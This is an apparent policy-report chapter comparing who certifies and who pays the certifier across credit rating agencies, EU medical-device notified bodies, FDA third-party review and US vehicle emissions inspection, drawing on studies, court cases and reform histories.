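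### Why the market barely moved

According to an SEC staff report (2025), Moody's, S&P and Fitch accounted for 98.8 per cent of all outstanding NRSRO ratings in 2007. At the end of 2023, after sixteen years in which other agencies could formally enter the market, their share was still 94.15 per cent. They also collected 91.9 per cent of the industry's revenue that year.

That figure somewhat understates the change. Government securities make up more than three-quarters of outstanding ratings, and the three firms issue almost all of those. Without them, the firms' share falls to about 79 per cent. A.M. Best has more ratings of insurers than any other agency. Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), which grew out of LACE Financial, rated 63 per cent by value of the US commercial mortgage securities issued in 2023 outside government-backed programmes, more than Moody's or S&P. Several agencies often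 rate the same deal, so KBRA did not necessarily displace either firm. It rated less than 2 per cent of collateralised loan obligations, which bundle corporate loans, that year.

The newcomers struggled mainly because investors had copied the old standard into their own documents. Many pension funds and fund managers require ratings from particular agencies, and historically their guidelines often named the big three. Some bond indices also accept ratings only from certain agencies, which matters more as index funds grow. A company gains little by paying for a rating that its likely investors cannot use. According to an opinion piece in Open Banker, CalPERS, the largest US public pension fund, accepts only the big three's ratings in several investment programmes.

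An investment committee may have good reasons to name three familiar agencies. It can compare their ratings across thousands of bonds and decades of defaults, and nobody is likely to blame it for choosing Moody's. But by naming them, the committee recreates the circular test in private contracts, which the SEC's reforms do not cover. Congress also told federal agencies in 2010 to remove references to credit ratings from their rules, and the SEC later removed them from the net capital rule. By then the big three no longer needed the rule to keep most of their customers.

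Rules against conflicts of interest create another obstacle for small firms. An NRSRO may not issue a rating at the request of a client that supplied 10 per cent or more of its revenue in the previous year. A new agency may reach that limit with its first big customer, while a large one will rarely come near it. The SEC therefore gave temporary exemptions to LACE and Realpoint when they registered in 2008, and later to their successors, KBRA and Morningstar Credit Ratings. Both successors had argued that the limit would keep them from competing with the large agencies.

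The exemptions let KBRA start rating structured products, which are securities that arrangers build from pools of loans, and let Morningstar expand in that market. The SEC then extended each exemption twice to give the firms time to find more clients. In March 2026, it refused an exemption to Egan-Jones, which had sought one because of a large order from an insurance company. The SEC (2026) reasoned that Egan-Jones had been subject to the limit since 2007, already had varied clients, and would mostly give its ratings privately to the paying client. The limit can thus be a useful safeguard against an established agency but a barrier to a new one.

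### What official status was worth

Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, measured the value of NRSRO status by studying what happened when DBRS received it in February 2003. Investors could already see DBRS's ratings of some US companies. The new status let regulated investors use those ratings for regulatory purposes, but did not make the ratings better informed. If the status mattered, companies that DBRS rated higher than other agencies did should have been able to borrow more cheaply afterwards.

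A DBRS rating one notch better than the other agencies' ratings corresponded to a fall of 0.39 percentage points in a company's cost of debt, which would save $1.95 million a year on a $500 million bond. The effect came from cases where DBRS gave the better rating, and it was larger for bonds close to the line between investment grade and speculative grade, where many investment rules change.

The regulatory explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that investors took the SEC's decision as a sign that DBRS was competent. If they had, its unfavourable ratings should have become more influential too, but they had little effect. The regulatory explanation also implies that official status made a DBRS rating most useful to a borrower when DBRS was more generous than its competitors.

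The protected firms may also have become less careful. Behr, Kisgen and Taillard (2018), in *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, found that companies rated by Moody's after the SEC adopted its rule in June 1975 were more likely to default or suffer other negative credit events than companies given the same rating before it. They interpret this to mean that regulation increased demand for ratings and kept rivals out, so Moody's had less to lose from being wrong.

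Some of the rating inflation after 1975 may have come from the agencies' switch to charging bond issuers instead of investors, rather than from the rule, although Moody's switched in 1970, five years before the rule. S&P switched in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did while S&P still charged investors, and that the difference disappeared once S&P charged issuers too.

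### When more agencies make ratings worse

In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that ratings got worse as competition increased, the opposite of what we would expect if protection from competition had made them worse. Fitch was already an NRSRO, but it was much smaller than Moody's and S&P until it expanded from the late 1990s, partly through mergers. It gained more market share in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare the two larger agencies' ratings across industries and over time.

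Where Fitch's market share was higher, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Those ratings were less closely related to bond yields and predicted defaults less well. This suggests that the ratings were not higher only because companies had become safer, since they should then have predicted defaults as well as before.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this finding in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They argue that the industries where Fitch did well also differed in other ways, and they find no effect of its market share once they account for those differences. Even if Becker and Milbourn are right, their result may be a poor guide to what a different kind of entrant would do, because they studied the growth of a firm that already had official status and, like its rivals, charged issuers.

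*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) explains how competition among rating agencies could do harm. In its model, a company that wants to sell a bond can see an agency's proposed rating before deciding whether to pay for it. The company can therefore discard bad ratings and publish good ones, which is called ratings shopping. Some investors take published ratings at face value, while others work out what the company may have hidden.

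In a hypothetical market, half of all bonds are good and will repay $100, and half are bad and will repay $50. Each rating agency is honest and classifies a bond correctly 80 per cent of the time. With a single agency, a bad bond has a 20 per cent chance of receiving a good rating. If agencies make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one gives a bad bond a good rating rises to 36 per cent with two agencies and 49 per cent with three.

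Now suppose there are two agencies and the company publishes one good rating. If the other agency had also liked the bond, the company would have published both ratings, so the missing one must be bad. The two opinions cancel out, so the bond is equally likely to be good or bad and is worth $75. A trusting investor sees a good rating from an agency that is right 80 per cent of the time and pays $90. The investor loses $15 on average, even though neither agency acted dishonestly.

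Rating agencies may not stay honest if the gain from lying exceeds the expected loss. Suppose a false good rating earns an agency $1 million and has a 10 per cent chance of being exposed when the bond fails. If exposure would cost the agency future business worth $15 million, the expected loss is $1.5 million and lying does not pay. If competitors cut the value of that future business to $7.5 million, the expected loss falls to $750,000 and lying pays. A boom also lowers the expected loss, because fewer bonds fail and the agency is less likely to be caught. Bolton and colleagues conclude that agencies are more prone to inflate ratings in good times and when more investors are trusting.

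The model fits structured products better than corporate bonds. Moody's and S&P rate almost every large US corporate bond, so a company cannot easily hide an unfavourable opinion issued by either agency. Shopping is easier for structured products because the arranger can change the design or approach another agency before anything becomes public. Bolton and colleagues recommend that agencies collect their fees before proposing a rating and that every rating be published. The Franken amendment, a 2010 Senate proposal, would have gone further by having a board assign the agencies.

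Private ratings, which only the client and selected investors can see, are now the main concern. US insurers use them to determine how much capital they must hold, so a higher rating saves them money. Small and medium NRSROs issue more than 80 per cent of the private ratings on insurers' investments. Institutional Investor reports that the big three rated roughly 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while specialised firms rated about 2,000 in 2019 and about 7,000 in 2023. Much of the smaller agencies' growth has therefore come from ratings that outsiders cannot inspect.

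The Royal Gazette describes a review by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organisation of US state insurance regulators, of 109 securities that its staff had rated and that later received private ratings. The private ratings were three notches higher on average. The association withdrew the review for further editing after the industry objected, and had not published a new version. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) also estimates that privately rated bonds carry extra risk worth about three notches, but attributes a substantial part of it to the difficulty of selling the bonds rather than to a hidden danger of default. The three-notch gap should therefore not be attributed entirely to leniency.

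An entrant can have a better effect when investors pay it instead of the companies it rates. In *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings before and after Egan-Jones, then paid by investors, began covering each company. S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk afterwards. This suggests that a rival with no need to please the rated company can embarrass an established agency into doing better work. Egan-Jones may have chosen companies where S&P was about to improve anyway, but the contrast with Fitch is plausible.

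The old recognition test had kept such a firm waiting for years. But admitting more firms did not preserve the variety that made some of them useful, because several of the new NRSROs later moved toward the incumbents' business model. KBRA and Morningstar sought exemptions from the 10 per cent limit because they wanted to charge issuers, while their predecessors, LACE and Realpoint, had sold ratings to subscribers.

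### Capture or neglect

The first argument for capture is that the established agencies gained from the standard. *An Economic Analysis of the SEC's Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization (NRSRO)*, a paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, concludes that the standard shielded them from competition. The DBRS episode shows that the status had financial value. The established agencies absorbed the few rivals that obtained it, and the 2006 Act then exempted existing NRSROs from a requirement that newcomers had to meet.

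The SEC also knew of a better alternative. The Department of Justice's *DOJ Urges SEC to Increase Competition for Securities Ratings Agencies* (1998) said the department broadly supported the 1997 proposal but wanted the SEC to change it so that new agencies could enter more easily. Moody's and Duff & Phelps, another NRSRO at the time, also filed comments on the proposal. The SEC did not adopt it, and the incumbents kept their protection for almost another decade.

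The first argument for neglect is the rule's origin. The SEC adopted the term in 1975 only to calculate brokers' capital, and the rating agencies did not need to ask for it. Congress and other regulators then spread it without considering how a new firm would qualify. The SEC said it did not act on the 1997 proposal because of concerns about the proposed standards and because wider reviews of the industry had begun. This could be an excuse, but federal agencies are often slow to make rules even when no one lobbies for delay.

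At least one incumbent also criticised regulators' reliance on ratings. In a 1995 speech titled *Ratings in Regulation: A Petition to the Gorillas*, Moody's executive Thomas McGuire argued that it encouraged issuers to shop for lenient agencies. Moody's may have wanted less competition from generous rivals rather than acted out of public spirit, but the speech is still evidence against the simple account in which the incumbents designed the system and defended every part of it.

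The evidence only partly meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The recognition test probably harmed the public by excluding firms without measuring whether their ratings were accurate. The evidence that policy shifted toward the incumbents is weaker, since the SEC mostly left an old rule in place, although the exemption in the 2006 Act favoured existing firms. The evidence of intent and causation is weakest, because filing a comment or buying a competitor does not show that a rating agency persuaded the SEC to keep the barrier.

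On this evidence, neglect better explains how the barrier arose, but capture may explain why it lasted. The two are hard to separate because the undefined rule already favoured the incumbents. They could benefit from delay without lobbying for it, while Egan-Jones and other outsiders had to persuade the SEC to act. There would therefore probably be little record of lobbying under either explanation.

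## Competence requirements and the choice of authority in medical device certification

In credit rating, a vague test protected the firms already in business, whereas in the European Union's system for medical devices, some certifiers were far too lenient. National authorities had approved about 80 of these organisations by 2012. After a scandal over breast implants, EU legislators made all of them qualify again under stricter criteria, and manufacturers then struggled to find anyone to certify their products.

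A company needs a CE marking to sell a medical device in the EU. It can apply the marking itself to most low-risk products, such as sticking plasters. For riskier products it must first hire a notified body, usually a private company, to check the device's technical file and the factory's quality controls. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), Europe has more than 38,000 medical technology companies, and about 90 per cent of them are small or medium-sized.

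### How a manufacturer can shop twice

Each member state designates its own notified bodies, but their certificates are valid throughout the EU. A French manufacturer can hire a notified body in Germany or Slovakia, and it pays whichever one it chooses. It can therefore look for a certifier that is cheap, quick or undemanding.

The authorities that designate notified bodies also differ in strictness. Suppose a country with 2 per cent of the EU's patients designates a careless notified body. If the devices it certifies sell evenly across the EU, 98 per cent of the patients they injure will live elsewhere, while the notified body's jobs and tax revenue stay at home. Even an honest authority may supervise loosely, because inspectors cost money and most of the benefit would go to patients in other countries.

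A testing company with offices in several countries can also seek designation where it expects the easiest assessment, much as a car maker can choose among national type-approval authorities. Strict supervision in Germany then does little to protect German patients, because a manufacturer can sell the same device there with a certificate from a laxer country.

### What TÜV Rheinland missed at PIP

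The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants for almost two decades. It closed in 2010, after investigators discovered that it had been using cheap industrial silicone in place of medical gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received its implants, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*. PIP's notified body, the large German testing company TÜV Rheinland, announced its factory visits in advance, which gave PIP time to hide the industrial gel.

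French courts disagreed for years about what TÜV Rheinland should have noticed. In 2013 a court in Toulon found that the company had failed in its duties and ordered it to pay about $3,300 to each of some 1,700 women. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned the judgment in 2015, reasoning that a notified body did not have to take samples or test implants already on sale.

In a 2017 case brought by a German patient, the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But as Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains, a notified body that has evidence of a problem must take every step needed to meet its obligations. The court left compensation to national law, and Taylor Wessing (2017), another law firm, pointed out that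 national courts apply different rules. The same lapse could therefore cost a notified body more in one country than in another.

In October 2018 France's highest court threw out the ruling that had cleared the certifier TÜV Rheinland (Reuters, *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case*, 2018). The company's inspectors had said they checked the raw material records of PIP, the implant maker. The court reasoned that they should then have investigated further, which might have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold.

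The case went back to the appeal courts, which reached very different conclusions. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) emphasises that the Paris court dismissed many of the women's claims. In May 2023, thirteen years after PIP closed, the highest court issued four more decisions, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023).

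PIP is a poor example of shopping for a lenient certifier, because TÜV Rheinland was well known and had no reputation for leniency. It had the experience, staff and money to pass almost any eligibility test. It failed in how it did the work, and simply comparing PIP's purchases with its sales might have exposed the fraud. To prevent another PIP, a regulator therefore has to specify what certifiers must check as well as who may certify.

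### The hip that did not exist

Better evidence of shopping comes from 2012, when undercover reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph*, a British newspaper, tried to get approval for a fictitious hip implant. They posed as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer. Experts helped them describe a large metal-on-metal hip modelled on one its maker had recalled two years earlier because it was unsafe. They presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012).

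The hip received provisional approval in Slovakia and then in the Czech Republic. According to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*, one representative of a notified body said they were on the side of the manufacturer, not the patients, and the fee depended on whether the device passed. The allegations in Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* include advice on how to pass off products made elsewhere as locally manufactured. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes how the BMJ's investigations editor found an organisation in Seoul offering to certify products for Europe. A European authority would find it hard to supervise work done there.

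The reporters approached fewer than a fifth of the 78 notified bodies, and provisional approval is not a certificate, so the investigation does not show how common this leniency was. But a dishonest manufacturer needs only one lenient certifier. The evidence about the authorities is weaker, because the reporters showed that some had designated lenient notified bodies but not that those bodies had chosen them for their leniency.

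### Stricter criteria for everyone

EU governments began by increasing scrutiny of the authorities that approve notified bodies. From 2013, experts from the Commission and other member states assessed notified bodies jointly with national officials, so an authority could no longer approve a domestic applicant without foreign colleagues seeing its work.

The EU then replaced its older device laws with Regulation 2017/745, the Medical Devices Regulation, which made joint assessments a permanent part of designation. Annex VII sets the eligibility criteria. A notified body needs liability insurance, documented procedures and its own clinical experts. It may not design, make or sell devices or advise manufacturers on them, and its assessors' pay may not depend on their findings. Someone who reviews a product file needs a relevant degree and four years' professional experience, including two years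 with the design, manufacture, testing or use of the kind of device under review.

The experience requirement keeps out amateurs, but device manufacturers are among the main places to get that experience. Frontier developers similarly control who gains experience with unreleased models.

Other parts of the Regulation deal with the failures at PIP. Notified bodies must inspect factories without warning at least once every five years and must normally change the lead auditor after three years. Legislators did not change the client-pays model, so a manufacturer can still go abroad to find a certifier.

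They also required all existing notified bodies to go through a complete new designation, as the German industry association SPECTARIS (2024) noted. US legislators, by contrast, had given existing credit rating agencies an exemption in 2006. The European approach was fairer to newcomers and gave authorities a chance to remove weak certifiers, but it left the whole industry waiting for approval at the same time.

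### The shortage after 2017

Notified bodies could apply for designation under the new Regulation from November 2017, and the first received it in January 2019. Only about 20 had received it when the Regulation took effect in May 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic.

| Date | Notified bodies for medical devices | Deadline for replacing old certificates |
|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | 78, under the old laws | None |
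| May 2021 | About 20, under the new Regulation | May 2024 |
| May 2024 | 49 | End of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk |
| December 2025 | 51 | Unchanged |

The fall from 78 to 51 overstates the loss of capacity. Some of the 78 were British and left the EU system with Brexit, and BVMed, which represents German device makers, said in 2024 that the remaining notified bodies had greatly increased their staff. But it also said that three years after the new system took effect, manufacturers had moved less than a third of the necessary certificates to it. A separate regulation covers laboratory tests such as those for HIV, and only 19 notified bodies could certify such tests by December 2025.

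A simplified example shows how the delay built up. Suppose manufacturers need to replace 20,000 certificates and each notified body can issue 100 a year. Fifty notified bodies would finish in four years, but twenty would need ten years. If the deadline is three years away, even fifty would be too few. Legislators then have to choose between letting safe devices disappear from hospitals and extending old certificates.

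The EU extended the deadlines. According to the European Commission, critical devices were at risk of disappearing from the market because existing products had to meet much stricter requirements, notified bodies lacked capacity and manufacturers had not prepared. The eligibility criteria therefore caused only part of the shortage. Notified bodies would have had more work even under a generous designation policy, because the Regulation also required more clinical evidence for each device.

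Small manufacturers had the most to lose because they spread the cost of certification over fewer units. In a hypothetical case where certification costs €100,000, a company selling 50,000 units of a device can recover the cost by adding €2 to the price, while one selling 500 units would have to add €200. The European Commission thinks that overly demanding requirements may lead smaller firms to withdraw products or delay launches.

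Manufacturers also had trouble finding out what certification would cost. SPECTARIS complained in 2024 that notified bodies did not publish comparable prices, although the Regulation requires them to make their standard fees public. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) confirms that notified bodies' quotations varied widely and often gave no reliable estimate of the total cost.

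### Quality, supply or both

The Commission concluded in its own evaluation that the stricter system had made devices safer and the market more transparent, but at "high and often disproportionate" cost. Amand-Eeckhout, a researcher at the European Parliament, reports in *Medical devices* (2026) that the evaluation also found delays in patients' access to devices.

The evidence on supply is stronger than the evidence on quality, because anyone can count notified bodies and expired deadlines. Measuring quality would require knowing how many unsafe devices notified bodies let through before and after the change. A regulator could estimate this by repeating the fictitious hip experiment every few years, with files that contain known faults. This proficiency test for notified bodies would also show whether four years' professional experience makes a reviewer better at finding faults.

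The stricter criteria also failed to make notified bodies behave alike. According to the evaluation, a "fragmented and lengthy" designation process limits capacity and leads to inconsistent supervision, which makes certification less consistent. Manufacturers therefore still have reasons to shop around, although some are now looking for speed rather than leniency.

Much of the damage came from designating notified bodies under the new criteria while the manufacturers' deadline was already set. Legislators could have kept the same criteria but set the deadline only once enough notified bodies were ready. They could also have let existing notified bodies continue certifying low-risk devices while awaiting reassessment. That would have left some weak notified bodies in business for longer, but the extensions kept certificates from the old system in use for years anyway.

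### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Commission proposed a wider reform in December 2025 that would drop the five-year limit on certificates, accept more kinds of clinical evidence and move some devices into lower risk classes, according to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*. EU Reporter's *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules* (2025) reports that the Commission expects this to save €3.3 billion a year. Member states would keep responsibility for notified bodies, but experts from other countries and the Commission would help monitor as well as designate them.

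The Commission could change some procedures without waiting for Parliament. Its May 2026 regulation allows a notified body 30 days to review an application and sign a contract, 120 days to audit the quality system, 90 days to check a product and 20 days to issue a certificate. The total is 170 days if the audit and the product check run in parallel. Certification can still take much longer, because the clock stops while the manufacturer answers questions, and a notified body can usually stop it up to four times during each check.

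Notified bodies must also warn a manufacturer before costs rise more than 10 per cent above the estimate, and publish reports on their timelines and costs. This should help small firms, which can rarely seek quotations from ten certifiers. The reports also make it easier for manufacturers to shop for the fastest certifier, and they do not have to include how many faults each certifier finds or misses.

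Parliament's health committee approved the wider reform on 3 December 2026. The committee largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote later in the month, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). National governments must also agree before the reform becomes law.

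### Third-party review in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives outside reviewers a much smaller role. It clears about 3,000 devices a year through its 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A 1997 law lets manufacturers of eligible devices hire an accredited company to do the main review, but the FDA still makes the final decision.

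The FDA accredits the reviewers itself and has reassessed them every three years since Congress changed the law in 2012. A reviewer must be independent of device makers and may not design, manufacture or sell devices. Congress barred reviewers from handling permanent implants such as breast implants and artificial hips, devices that sustain life, products with no existing equivalent, and any device in the riskiest class.

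The client-pays model also applies here, but there is only one accrediting authority, so a reviewer cannot look for a more lenient one. The FDA reads every recommendation and can compare the reviewers' opinions with its own.

The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026) covers October 2022 to March 2026. The agency closed 233 submissions in that period, and outside reviewers had recommended clearance for every one. The FDA cleared 203 and refused nine. Companies withdrew most of the rest.

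Reviewers may have had good reasons for never recommending refusal. A manufacturer can correct its file before the reviewer sends it to the FDA, and weak applicants may give up earlier. But the FDA refused about 4 per cent of the submissions that it decided on the merits, all of which had a favourable recommendation. In the EU, no regulator would have made that second check on most devices before they went on sale.

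FDA staff have also doubted the quality of outside reviews. They often repeated the work, which removed the main advantage of using an outside reviewer. In 2018 the agency promised to end routine repetition. The delays then got worse during the pandemic. In August 2021 the FDA withdrew one company's accreditation because it had misrepresented the identity, qualifications and signature of its final reviewer.

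Few manufacturers have used the programme. Its share of 510(k) reviews fell from a peak of 9.3 per cent in 2008 to 2.4 per cent in 2020, and the 67 submissions accepted in the 2025 fiscal year suggest that it has not recovered. Manufacturers can instead submit directly to the FDA, which in 2023 charged $19,870, or $4,967 for a small business. An outside reviewer has to offer an advantage over this, usually speed, but the average case in the 2025 fiscal year still took 141 days from the reviewer's receipt of the file to the FDA's decision.

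The FDA report lists nine reviewers, so the accreditation criteria did not prevent firms from entering. But two of the reviewers handled 244 of the 255 submissions accepted between October 2022 and March 2026, and the other seven handled 11. An AI law that opens evaluation to many firms but makes it voluntary could have a similar result, with work for only a few of the eligible evaluators.

### Who lobbied for which rules

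Manufacturers and certifiers benefited from the looseness of the original European system, but they did not necessarily design it. The EU used notified bodies for many kinds of products, including toys and machinery, and extended the method to medical devices. As with the SEC's net capital rule, officials took an arrangement designed for one purpose and used it for a more serious one.

The debate over how to replace that system offers more evidence of capture. In July 2013 a committee of the European Parliament voted 32 to 0 for tougher checks on high-risk devices and notified bodies than the Commission had proposed, according to Citeline's *European Parliament Committee Proposes Enhanced Device Reg Reforms*. Some members wanted to go further and have a central public authority approve the riskiest devices, but the final Regulation left those decisions with notified bodies.

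Bowers and Cohen, reporting in the BMJ with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, blamed device industry lobbyists for wrecking the bolder plans. They found that the lobbyists had won over senior EU politicians and officials with misleading claims. Their account comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard than anything in the history of credit rating, because it identifies an interested party, the change it wanted and the people it persuaded.

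It is harder to show that the outcome harmed patients. Central approval might have stopped some dangerous implants, but it might also have delayed useful ones. The reporters copied a recalled hip, and the FDA itself had cleared a version of that hip. The lobbying was also about whether to keep notified bodies in charge, so it does not explain the criteria for becoming one.

Annex VII does not look like a rule that existing notified bodies wrote for themselves. They had to requalify with everyone else, and many did not reappear under the new Regulation. Those that requalified had fewer competitors and far more work, but benefiting from the rule afterward does not show that they sought it.

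The current reform has divided the two industries. Device makers want quicker certification, lower costs and easier rules for niche products. BVMed has asked for a faster route for innovations, and SPECTARIS for binding quotations. Device makers have political support, since the European Parliament and nine member states, including France and Germany, had asked for changes before the Commission proposed any.

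Notified bodies want to keep regular recertification. ZWP online, a dental news site, reported that their European association, Team-NB, joined other testing groups in an open letter warning that the reform would greatly reduce safety. TÜV-Verband, the German association of TÜV testing companies, also signed the letter. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Überarbeitung der Medizinprodukteverordnung MDR 2017/745/EU* (2026), lists keeping recertification and refusing further deadline extensions among its aims. The entry also lists seven submissions to German ministries and members of parliament between October 2024 and June 2026.

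Notified bodies earn repeat fees from recertification, so they have an obvious reason to defend it, though they may be right that it catches dangerous devices before anyone is hurt. Manufacturers have just as obvious a reason to call it wasteful, and they may be right about products that have been safe for twenty years. Both groups are knowingly seeking rules that would benefit them, which meets part of the test for capture. Whether either is also steering the rules away from the public's interest depends on how many unsafe devices recertification catches. Notified bodies are best placed to publish that figure, but the Commission has required them to report only their speed and prices.

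## Who chooses and pays the tester in emissions inspection

Regulators rarely know how many unsafe devices a certifier has approved. Car inspections are easier to check, because stations log millions of results and an official can retest the same car. Economists have used such records to measure how often testers pass cars that should fail, and how much that depends on who chooses and pays the tester.

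### Garages against central contractors

In 1990 Congress told states with serious air pollution to inspect cars more strictly. A badly maintained car can emit 2 to 17 times as much pollution as its maker intended, according to *Limited New Data on Inspection and Maintenance Program's Effectiveness* (1996), a report by GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress. In 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued rules for 83 areas in 23 states, and a dispute followed over who should do the testing.

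States could choose between two systems. In a test-and-repair system, garages and car dealers test cars and can also fix the ones that fail. In a test-only system, inspectors may not make repairs, and a state would typically hire a contractor to run a few large stations.

The EPA favoured test-only stations. Each state had to submit a plan for cutting emissions, and the agency awarded credits for each part of it. If a state let the same garages test and repair cars, the EPA halved the credits for tailpipe tests unless the state had data showing that its garages did better. Because a plan had other parts too, the whole programme usually lost 35 to 45 per cent of its credits. A plan worth 100 credits with test-only stations might earn only 60 with garages, and the state would have to make up the other 40 elsewhere, for instance by setting stricter limits for factories. Some states complained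 that this left them no real choice.

The EPA argued that garages had a conflict of interest, since a garage might pass a dirty car because the owner was a regular customer or because its own mechanics had repaired the emission controls. The agency based the discount on undercover audits, roadside checks for tampering and special studies, and in May 1994 a federal appeals court found "ample evidence" for the discount.

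Garages wanted to keep testing because it brought in repair customers, and a garage could lose money on a test and still profit from the customer. New York State later fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) cites an estimate that the owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee would spend more than $2,200 a year on service and repairs, and garages typically kept about half of such spending as gross profit.

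Contractors had the opposite interest, because a ban on testers doing repairs would remove thousands of competing garages at once. A long contract would also guarantee the winner a steady supply of drivers. Pennsylvania hired one such contractor, Envirotest, to build a network of stations, then cancelled the programme and agreed to pay the company $145 million. Each industry defined a suitable tester in a way that would bring it business, but both had a respectable argument, since garages were convenient and contractors had no repair customers to please.

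State politicians had to consider drivers, who might have to take a failing car from the test station to a garage and back. In California, which relied on private garages, a state senate committee commissioned a study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND reported in October 1994 that it had found no empirical evidence that required separating testing from repair. A second California study found little difference between the two systems. The EPA rejected both studies' methods. California had meanwhile reached a compromise with the agency that gave each industry part of the market: the state would send the cars most likely to be dirty to test-only stations and leave the rest to garages.

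In November 1995 Congress settled the national dispute largely in the garages' favour. The new law, reproduced in the EPA memo *Guidance on Interim Approval of I/M Plans* (Oge, 1995), barred the agency from requiring test-only stations that used I/M240, an elaborate test in which a car runs on rollers. Legislators considered that test impractical for ordinary garages, so requiring it could have excluded them even if testers were allowed to do repairs. The law also abolished the automatic discount. States could claim whatever credits they estimated in good faith, but after 18 months they needed data to support the claim. EPA's *Additional Flexibility Amendments to Vehicle Inspection Maintenance Program Requirements* (2000) removed the discount from the agency's regulations.

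Congress had little new evidence. The EPA had done no audits since 1992, and none of the 23 states had audit data suitable for comparing the two systems. New Jersey used both, but it audited every test-only station twice a year and audited garages mainly in response to complaints or other signs of trouble, so it could not fairly compare the results. GAO found no clear consensus in the few studies that compared the two systems.

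By Carpenter and Moss's standard, policy clearly moved toward an identifiable interest, and garages had a strong motive to seek the change. Showing that they caused it is harder, because states had their own objections to the discount. The legislators also argued that Congress had never meant the EPA to impose central testing. Their law at least required states to produce results eventually. Oge suggested testing a random sample of 1 to 2 per cent of cars under controlled conditions, to judge a system by how clean the cars were instead of by who ran the stations.

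### What a lenient garage gains

Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, found that California inspectors tended to help cars pass, even though garages that also did repairs could charge to fix the cars they failed. State officials also tested about 2,500 randomly chosen cars a year at the roadside, with no consequences for the driver, and similar cars failed far less often at private garages. Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, estimates that inspectors' help lowered the overall failure rate from about 40 to about 20 per cent.

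Some of that help may have been innocent. An inspector can improve a car's readings by warming up the engine, and a driver may have had the car serviced before a scheduled test. But inspectors' leniency also varied with their financial incentives. Drivers had less reason to fear failing when a warranty covered emission repairs, and new-car dealers were no more lenient with recent models than state officials were. Chain stores failed more cars than independent garages did, and so did firms with many inspectors. An employee in a large workshop gains little personally from keeping one customer happy.

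Drivers were 30 per cent more likely to return to a station where their car had passed than to one where it had failed. Hubbard estimates that failing one more car a month would eventually cost a station about $98 a month in inspection revenue and $47 in profit. Stations with high failure rates also attracted fewer drivers overall, even though regulators had kept those rates from being published. Publishing them could help drivers find the most lenient station, so a regulator may do better to collect the rates without publishing them.

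Stricter standards may not solve the problem. Pierce and Snyder (2012), in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, studied New York's move to stricter emission limits. More than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the limits took effect, and legitimate repairs could not explain this.

### Competing stations in New York

New York began using a computer-based test for newer cars in 2004. The inspector connects to the car's diagnostic system and reads the faults it has recorded, so the result depends less on the inspector's judgement. Mechanics can still cheat, for instance by erasing the fault records shortly before the test. Bennett and colleagues analysed all 28 million of these tests carried out on ordinary petrol vehicles at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010.

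They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and compared pass rates, adjusting for a car's mileage, age, make and model, and for the neighbourhood and year. Each additional rival was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate, which averaged 93 per cent. Since only 7 per cent of cars failed, this means that with one more rival nearby, a little over 1 per cent of the cars that would otherwise have failed passed. They attribute at least 39,000 improper passes over the four years to competition.

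Busy neighbourhoods differ from quiet ones in many ways, so the study looked for patterns that competition would explain better than location. Nearby rivals did not raise pass rates at stations that inspect only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Rivals also had no clear effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

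The testing rules also made cheating easier with older cars. After a mechanic erases a car's fault records, the diagnostic system needs time to complete its checks again. Inspectors could test cars from 1996 to 2000 with two checks incomplete, but newer cars with only one. Each rival raised the older cars' pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer cars' rate. If wealthier drivers or better roads explained the overall result, the effect would be unlikely to stop at the 2001 model year.

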